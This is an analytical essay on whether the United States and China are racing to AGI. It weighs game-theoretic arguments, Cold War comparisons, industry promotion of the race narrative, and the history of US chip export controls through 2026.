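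This argument is strong even for someone who doubts that the prize is large, because the fear of losing can justify racing by itself. In the first version of the game, with a prize of 3, if restraining alone led to lasting subjection, worth −3 instead of 0, restraint would be better only if the chance that the rival restrains were above 80%. Few officials in either country would trust the other that much.

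Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI safer. A country that is far ahead can use part of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment and work more on safety, while a country level with its rival would fall behind if it did the same. He also saw racing as the way to get cooperation later. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he expected it to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting limits on superintelligence and common safety rules.

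There are two other arguments for speed. Researchers may need more capable systems to study before they can learn how to control them, and those systems could help with the research. Useful AI could also cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would do harm even if no rival exists.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This is reasonable if AGI is near and would be decisive, and if China is trying to build it, because a country can recover from spending too much on AI but not from falling under a rival's permanent control.

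### Is the prize that large?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single advance would be decisive. In their example, AI improves through numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. To win, a country would need to be far ahead as well as first, and its rival could shorten the lead by theft or sabotage. People generally rate AI companies at two or three on a five-point security scale, on which only the top level would protect against the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state.

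The possibility of theft and sabotage reduces what a country can gain by winning an AI race, which weakens the case for racing. It also increases the danger of war, because a government that expects to lose everything may attack a rival's data centre.

Knowledge can also spread without theft. Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors shifted their efforts to it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Similarly, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to overtake Google. Moving faster can therefore help the followers as well as the leader.

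They acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chips. They say both depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down, while AI knowledge spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. But the most advanced AI chips depend on those same machines, so the United States could keep its lead in computing power much longer than its lead in models.

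A company could also slow the leaks by keeping its best model to itself, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. Several laboratories already have stronger models than the ones they sell, so ideas may not keep spreading as quickly once they are valuable enough to hide.

Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if its progress kept compounding, and they expect diminishing returns instead. They also expect chips, factories and electricity to become the main limits. They say that in 2024 China added more generating capacity than the entire American grid. Unless a lead can grow without limit, they argue, the United States could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling China, which is not what most people mean by winning a race. American officials therefore have good reason to say what they mean by victory, though some supporters of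 racing have already done so.

### The danger of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three risks for a country that races. It could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. Two of these researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent.

They worry about war partly because nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles. Two countries could each expect to win a war because they disagree about whose AI is better. A government might also strike early if it thought its rival was close to a decisive advantage. The three doubt that either country would knowingly start a nuclear war over data centres, especially while officials consider superintelligence science fiction. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban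 missile crisis. A dispute over Taiwan, where companies make many of the world's advanced chips, could combine the two fears.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that arms races between rivals, such as the United States and China, are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. The arms may not cause the wars, since countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm. Richardson found that historians mentioned arms races in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

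The risk of losing control of AI changes the game more than the risk of war does, because both players can lose everything to an AI that isn't one of the players. Even with a prize of 5, restraint can be the better choice if the outcome when both race is bad enough. If the rival is equally likely to race or hold back, restraint is better when the payoff from both racing is below −1.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed makes this outcome more likely. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if competitive pressure keeps a company from stopping when it finds that one is. Even if AI systems could be controlled, their owners could still misuse them, and governments could still hand over more and more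 decisions to them in order to keep up.

Aschenbrenner would reply that a longer lead gives the leader time to stop. But the current lead is about three months, which leaves little time for that. Laws, inspections and negotiations would take as long as they do now even if AI sped up its own development. AI researchers might get a great deal of safety work done in three months, but that would still be a short time in which to decide whether to trust their results.

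Rendall and colleagues also question what the United States would do with a lead. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack first and the American government chooses to use the lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. The same doubts apply to China. A lead could still improve safety, but only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and years of racing would make that harder.

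### Whether restraint can work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn their arguments into payoff tables. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because it is dangerous, and that of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the prize is doubtful. They write that with these changes, racing is no longer the dominant choice.

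That is true only in a narrow sense. With those payoffs, a country does equally well by racing or restraining if its rival restrains, and better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. The argument works only after they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Restraint is then better if the chance that the rival restrains is above one third. They ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, but that order depends on cooperation working well, which supporters of racing doubt most.

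They also don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this certainty is unrealistic because a country's choices affect its rival's. If the United States holds back, China has less reason to fear American domination and may hold back too. This is plausible, but a rival could also see restraint as an opportunity, as in the scenario where the leader pauses and the follower doesn't.

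Countries can supplement trust with inspections, which could make a rival more likely to hold back, and penalties, which could make racing less attractive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed deterrence through sabotage, in which each country threatens to disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but fear it could lead to missile strikes if data centres became too secure for hackers to disable.

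In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on surviving the race rather than winning or slowing it, with more resilient systems and ways to counter an enemy's new weapons. In the terms of the game, this would make losing less terrible, so each side would need less confidence in the other before it could restrain itself. The strategy would be useful whether or not China is racing.

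### Cold War comparisons

Americans have overestimated a rival before. In 1955 the Soviet air force appears to have flown the same few bombers past spectators several times at an air display. American officials came to fear a "bomber gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States. U-2 spy planes began flying over Soviet territory in 1956 and helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than officials had feared. By then the United States was already building bombers in large numbers.

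The launch of Sputnik in 1957 led to a similar scare about missiles. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government still carried out a large build-up, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more of these missiles than the United States.

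The missile gap looks much like the self-fulfilling race in the game, in which a false belief led to a build-up and the rival followed. But the Soviet Union might have built the missiles anyway, particularly after it had to back down over Cuba in 1962. Even with the archives of both countries partly open, it is hard to say how much of the later race the original mistake caused.

In the 1950s Americans were wrong about how many weapons the Soviet Union had. The comparison with AI fails on this important point, because anyone can now download a leading Chinese model and test it, and the tests confirm that China is close behind. If Americans are exaggerating, it is probably about what China intends to do with AI, which outsiders can't observe directly. The comparison fits unreleased models and secret military projects better, because outsiders have to guess at them.

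AI also differs from missiles in having many purposes and customers rather than one of each. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race for this reason, though they accept that it could include one in military uses. A government that stopped developing AI would also give up civilian uses such as medical research and office software, a loss it would not face by stopping missile production.

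The Manhattan Project is a poor model for a different reason. The United States began it partly for fear of a German bomb, learned by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one, and continued anyway. Its monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, but didn't give it control over the Soviet Union. This supports those who doubt that being first is decisive. However, the United States had few bombs in those years, and it couldn't use them to design better ones. People who expect AI to improve itself therefore have reason to think that a lead of four years, or even four months, would matter more with AI.

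The space race had a finish line, but the United States gained mainly prestige by reaching the Moon first. Prestige can be a strong motive for governments, and a country could want to announce the first AGI for the same reason, though that would be a far smaller prize than world domination.

The superpowers also helped each other avoid accidents while they competed. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But AI safety methods may be harder to share, because a technique that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

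### Invention or diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws a different lesson from history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power through diffusion. The country that spreads the technology across its whole economy gains the most, even if another country invents more.

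His best example is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, so under a theory based on invention it should have gained most. But the United States overtook the other powers in productivity, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised production through many American industries. The country had a broad supply of mechanical engineers who could adapt the new methods to ordinary factories. In the 1980s, Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States because of its strength in electronics. It didn't, Ding argues, because American companies and universities were better at putting computers to use.

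If Ding is right, reaching a new AI model a few months before a rival brings little advantage. Economic strength would depend more on how well hospitals, factories and government offices use AI ten or twenty years later, and the race to AGI would be mostly a distraction from that broader contest. China's plans, which emphasise use, look sensible on this theory, but Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. The United States could therefore come out ahead in the contest that China has chosen to emphasise.

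Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, apply similar reasoning to armed forces in a 2023 article on electricity and AI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. An army still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, which have to be manufactured.

Ding relies on a few industrial revolutions, each of which also had other causes. The countries in them had decades to adapt, because companies had to rebuild factories and train engineers before they benefited from electricity or computers. AI could shorten that period, since people can use a new model on the day a company releases it, and an agent could do some of the work of fitting AI into a business. If AI can also replace the engineers whose numbers mattered in Ding's cases, a country with the best models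 might spread them faster than its rivals, and invention and diffusion would no longer be separate contests.

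## Who promotes the race narrative, and how researchers have studied it

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to the New Yorker, one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". No public evidence of such a project has emerged since. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu retells the episode in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer in May 2026. She based much of the article on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper examines how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China.

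### How the story took hold

American fears of losing an AI race to China date mainly from July 2017, when the State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) notes that some Americans saw the plan as the start of a new period of technological competition. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon took this view in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, which placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race.

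Technology companies soon found the argument useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

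Companies that sell to the military used the same fear to argue for more spending. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would own it. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. According to Yi-Ling Liu, the Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

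The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, gave the argument official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. At least one person who worked there, Jason Matheny, later joined the Biden White House and helped prepare the chip controls of October 2022.

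After ChatGPT appeared that November, the word "race" changed meaning in Washington. The commission had treated AI as a broad source of economic and military strength, but officials increasingly worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected the same day that the evidence for a Chinese effort was "threadbare".

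### DeepSeek R1 as a "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The next day, when most Americans had not yet heard of DeepSeek, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Senator Schumer spoke in the Senate of a "Sputnik moment". Brown recalls in *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* that Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call". The comparison with Sputnik was loose, since the Soviet state had launched the satellite, while R1 came from a private company that let anyone download it.

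People drew opposite lessons from R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. The House Select Committee on China saw it as a reason to tighten chip controls. The committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the existing controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Chinese state media concluded that the controls had failed.

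Sacks's inference was weak, because Biden's order had not stopped OpenAI from releasing o1, a similar reasoning model, four months before R1. The committee had better reason to ask about smuggling. But DeepSeek trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful to sell legally in China, so R1's success did not by itself show that anyone had broken the rules.

### One argument, opposite demands

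By 2025 American companies were citing China to support almost everything they wanted from the government. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI action plan and brought it into every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language in Anthropic's and Google's comments.

| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it | What they stood to gain |
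|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | More customers |
| OpenAI | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Otherwise "America loses" | Lower costs and fewer lawsuits |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | China would integrate AI into its forces first | Contracts |
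| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | No safety-testing law in California | The law would "let China take the lead on AI" | Fewer obligations for companies it owns shares in |

The sharpest disagreement is over chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* (2026), a column reposted on QOSHE. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised him for emphasising safety at home while encouraging an arms race abroad. Nvidia called the chip controls "misguided". Sacks sided with Nvidia, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

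Both sides can accept that there is a race and still disagree about selling chips to China, because they disagree about what the race is over. Someone who thinks AGI is close and decisive, as Amodei does, has reason to deny China the means to build it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has dismissed the belief that AGI is near as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". If he is right, the aim should be to have as much of the world as possible using American technology, and selling chips serves that aim. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the policy also changed because American technology companies had earned about as much as they could under the controls and were looking for customers abroad.

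The demands are also inconsistent about the role of the state. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, found people citing the race to argue for less government action on competition law and data privacy, but more on industrial policy. A company can reasonably want both subsidies and light regulation, but the need to beat China doesn't explain why the government should help with subsidies but not with regulation.

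Lobbyists made the same appeal against state laws. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 used it against the California bill, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Lawfare reported that supporters of a ban on state AI laws ran advertisements the following year warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand." The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, made similar advertisements for Facebook and television. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

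The language was just as strong in late 2026. In August Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### From an early warning to a "fiction"

Academics began criticizing the race narrative almost as soon as it appeared. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017, four months after China published its plan. They separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, so they asked how researchers could describe AI development in ways that encouraged cooperation. They wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, including companies' competition for scarce talent and China's announced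 ambitions.

Their paper warned about what might happen but did not measure who was using the rhetoric or what effect it had. Paul Scharre gave a similar warning in an essay that CNAS (2019), a Washington defence think tank, republished in part. He thought the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached a stronger conclusion, arguing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the idea of the two countries racing to dominate the world began as a fiction and "in significant regards" still is one. Amadori and colleagues quote the passage at length. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger forms of this story are promoted almost only in the West. He says the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

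His clearest evidence about China is in an essay he wrote for The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also point to the reform programme that Party leaders adopted in 2024, which deals with economic development and dependence on foreign technology, and to an April 2025 law that promised private companies better protection. The government was not taking control of its AI companies through these measures, although a state can protect private business and still direct it towards AGI.

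*When the Chips Are Down* examines the American side. In her article based on it, Yi-Ling Liu traces the race argument from 2017 to 2026 through testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, political donations and officials' careers. She shows that companies with different products and different allies in government all used the argument, and that it persisted from Biden to Trump even though chip policy partly reversed. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told her it was an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done.

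Most of this evidence consists of examples, and speeches about China are easy to find. These examples don't show how often the same companies lobbied successfully without mentioning China. The count for OpenAI is more informative because it covers a whole document. The works on this subject are also less independent than their number suggests, because Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the 2018 paper and the Wire China essay, as well as *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and *When the Chips Are Down*.

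Other researchers have reached compatible conclusions using different methods. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes recurring themes in Congress's 2023 and 2024 "Oversight of AI" hearings. One theme was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Altman linked this to small businesses, which the researchers found contradictory in an industry where the largest companies buy startups or hire away their founders. A witness can praise American companies in this way without mentioning China, but mentioning a rival makes the praise sound more urgent.

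He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed academic and policy writing and found that the main cause of the Cold War framing was securitisation, the process by which officials and commentators come to treat a subject as a matter of national security. AI is easily treated this way because the same system can be used in a hospital or by an army. Their most useful objection is that accounts focused on the US and China leave out everyone else, and they want more research on how other countries, including poorer ones, develop AI for their own reasons.

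### Four readings of one chip

For their study *AI is Discursive, AI is Material* (2026), Liu and Widder examined how US government texts, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. (This is Shuxian Liu, not Yi-Ling Liu.) They organised the material around three themes: sovereignty, scale and openness. Their clearest example is the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used:

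| | Official texts | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | China's continued dependence on Nvidia's software |

Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but were more cautious than Xinhuanet, pointing out that it still depended on CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. American investors on Reddit cared more about their shares than about national security. Chinese and American officials had assumed that better AI required ever more computing power. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to need much less, yet Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up the assumption. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it even more urgent to build data centres and power stations.

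This is good evidence that officials fitted R1 into policies they already favoured. It also shows that Chinese people online did not simply repeat the state. *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) found something similar over a longer period, comparing the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, with Zhihu from 2011 to 2022. Both became more hostile to the United States but criticised it in very different ways.

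Liu and Widder go further and write that the race described in the commentary is not a fact, and that technology enthusiasts in both countries know this. Their comparison can't establish either claim. An engineer who says that China still depends on CUDA may believe in the race and think China is losing it. A Reddit user who asks what R1 means for Nvidia's shares may not have considered whether there is a race. Reddit and Zhihu users are also unrepresentative of the two publics, and Chinese users write under censorship. Differences in how people talk about a chip can't show whether the two governments are changing their policies in response to each other, which would require evidence about the governments' decisions.

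### How Chinese writers use the race

Xinhua accepted the idea of a race when China seemed to be winning. In February 2025 it celebrated DeepSeek's R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States. A Xinhuanet article in March accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry and said DeepSeek had destroyed the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI.

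Chinese academics joined in. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, wrote that month that DeepSeek had cast a shadow over America's technological monopoly and set off global competition, with AI as a key bargaining chip in geopolitics. An essay translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* gave the socialist system much of the credit for DeepSeek and attacked OpenAI for lobbying the US government on behalf of "democratic AI". The essay used OpenAI's contrast between two political systems but reversed which was good and which was bad.

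Some Chinese engineers would find both versions odd. One told a journalist interviewed by CJR, an American journalism magazine, that Americans thought China wanted to unseat them, but that "young people were inspired by new technology developments such as OpenAI".

By September 2026 the tone of some state media had changed. Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in Beijing Review three days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, argued that describing the rivalry simply as a race "can obscure as much as it reveals". Paraná pointed out that modern AI depends on researchers, companies and supply chains in many countries. He noted that American companies use the metaphor to argue for data centres and light regulation, and quoted OpenAI's statement that the United States "can and must win" the race. He also accepted that the companies' concerns reflect "a real technological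 rivalry", and he did not expect that rivalry to soften.

Beijing Review is a state magazine for foreign readers, and this was an opinion article, so it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. The argument also benefits the government, because the United States has less reason to deny China advanced chips if there is no race. But Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that he wanted to win superiority, or at least an advantage, in AI. If OpenAI's self-interest is a reason to discount its talk of a race, the Chinese government's self-interest is a reason to discount Beijing Review's rejection of it.

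The Chinese examples weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the narrative is almost entirely Western but don't refute it. He was writing about the narrative's stronger forms, and neither Xinhua nor these academics say that the first country to build AGI will rule the world.

### Who funds the two sides

Critics of the race narrative often point out who funds its promoters. Yi-Ling Liu names CSET and RAND among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. The gifts that supported RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) came from or through Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn and several others. RAND states that donors have no influence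 over its findings.

The critics have some of the same funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer and supports the centre where Yi-Ling Liu is a resident journalist, as she discloses in the article. When Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote his 2018 paper with Cave, he was running Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded. The paper won a prize sponsored by the Partnership on AI, which brings together leading AI companies, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*.

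Both sides get money from the same sources, so funding can't easily explain why they disagree. It may explain why CSET, RAND and Ó hÉigeartaigh all take AGI seriously, because the foundation does too, and researchers who think AGI is a distraction may find it harder to get its funding.

Some promoters have more direct financial interests. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing essays that called for a huge American build-out of computing power. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he profits if governments and companies follow his advice. But he would also make these investments if he sincerely believed his own forecast.

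### What the studies establish beyond motive

Nvidia sells more chips if export controls are loosened, and Anthropic may face weaker competition if they are tightened, but either company could still be right about which policy would keep the United States ahead. Suspicion of motives can also be used against critics of the race narrative. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Even if China welcomes such calls, cooperation isn't necessarily a bad idea.

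Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project seems to have been false. Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI also looks wrong, because American companies outspend Chinese ones several times over, and CSET found that the two armed forces were spending roughly the same on AI in 2020. Wang may have meant a narrower measure.

Other claims are well supported. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, David Feith argues that computing power is China's main weakness and that the United States should protect its lead. He cites estimates that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, about 1 to 2% as many. These figures support Feith's case for controls, but they weaken the argument that the United States is about to lose.

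The critics' central claim is that China's government is not racing to AGI. The best evidence for this comes from Chinese plans and budgets, and it holds whether or not American companies have lobbied. But parts of the case are already out of date. To show how little Chinese companies were investing, Yi-Ling Liu compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Within six months, DeepSeek had raised more than $20 billion, and its founder had told investors that AGI was the goal. A few large Chinese companies are now competing seriously for AGI, though that doesn't make it a state project.

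Some of the people who warn of a race clearly believe in it. Axios reporters recalled that Biden's officials were "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead. The officials were talking to journalists, so the conversations were not entirely private, but they were not asking for contracts. Schmidt and Wang, who had both promoted the contest with China, argued in 2025 against a Manhattan Project for AGI because it could provoke China, which suggests that they did not only want to frighten the government into spending more.

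The evidence is weakest on how much the narrative has changed government policy. Companies lobbied for policies, sometimes got them, and gave money to politicians who agreed with them. People who had worked at CSET and the National Security Commission on AI later held posts that let them restrict chips. But these officials could also read China's plan for themselves, and Chinese companies were catching up. Lobbying and Chinese progress were both pushing American policy in the same direction. To separate their effects, researchers would need to know what officials believed before and after the companies approached them, and most of the emails, drafts and meeting notes that could show this are not public.

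## What US policy made under the race frame has done

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training and running models that could help with weapons, spying, cyberattacks and disinformation. The rule also replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", in line with a presidential order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". That wording suggests a government racing to build a machine far beyond human ability, but officials could have all of the bureau's concerns without believing in a race to AGI.

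Critics say the race frame has led the United States to choose the wrong chip controls, weaken regulation at home and neglect more useful goals. But the two countries would compete over technology even if no one called it a race. To support their claim, critics need to show that a policy is harmful and also give some reason to think officials would have chosen differently without the frame.

### Chip controls since 2022

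The United States has been trying to tighten its export controls on China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The first sweeping rule on AI chips came on 7 October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT's release, so the fear of imminent AGI that spread through Washington after the release can't explain it. The older idea of a broad technological race may have contributed to the rule, since the National Security Commission on AI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

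CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the 2022 rule as a series of barriers. The United States first blocked the most powerful chips, then the machines and software China would need to make its own, and then the components for building those machines.

Officials scored chips by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, and the limit was 4,800, but a chip above the limit could still be exported to China if it exchanged data with other chips slowly enough. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for China, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links, and DeepSeek trained on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) removed this exception. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about half the limit but had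 plenty of fast memory, which made it much better for running models than for training them.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, says the bureau put its rules into force before the public had finished commenting, partly to prevent stockpiling. Even so, Chinese companies had several months to buy H800s before the October 2023 rule.

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
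|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most powerful chips and for chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Slow links no longer exempt a chip | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule would require licences for advanced chips worldwide | None, because officials never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Sales of the H20 blocked | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Officials promise licences for the H20 | Looser |
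| September 2025 | Controls extended to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Tighter for a few weeks, then suspended |
| January 2026 | Officials consider H200 sales case by case instead of normally refusing them | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too | Less room for evasion |
| November 2026 | Licences required for large-scale remote access | Tighter |

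Trade bargaining explains several of the reversals better than developments in Chinese AI do. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links the two changes on the H20 to the tariff dispute. The trade truce also led to the suspension of the affiliates rule, which would have extended restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Without the rule, those companies can buy what their owners can't. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* kept the rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

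Trump was open about these trade-offs. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump also said he understood both sides.

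The United States has relaxed chip controls to protect a trade truce with China, which it would hardly have done if it were convinced that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world permanently. So whatever American officials say about the race, winning it has not been their overriding concern. Officials have also used the race to justify both tighter and looser controls, since some want to deny China chips and others want the world to depend on American ones. This makes it hard to blame the race frame for any particular chip rule.

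### The chips Beijing turned away

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

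The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales. To protect American buyers, it limited Nvidia's shipments to China to half the number of these chips that the company shipped to US customers. It also required Chinese buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

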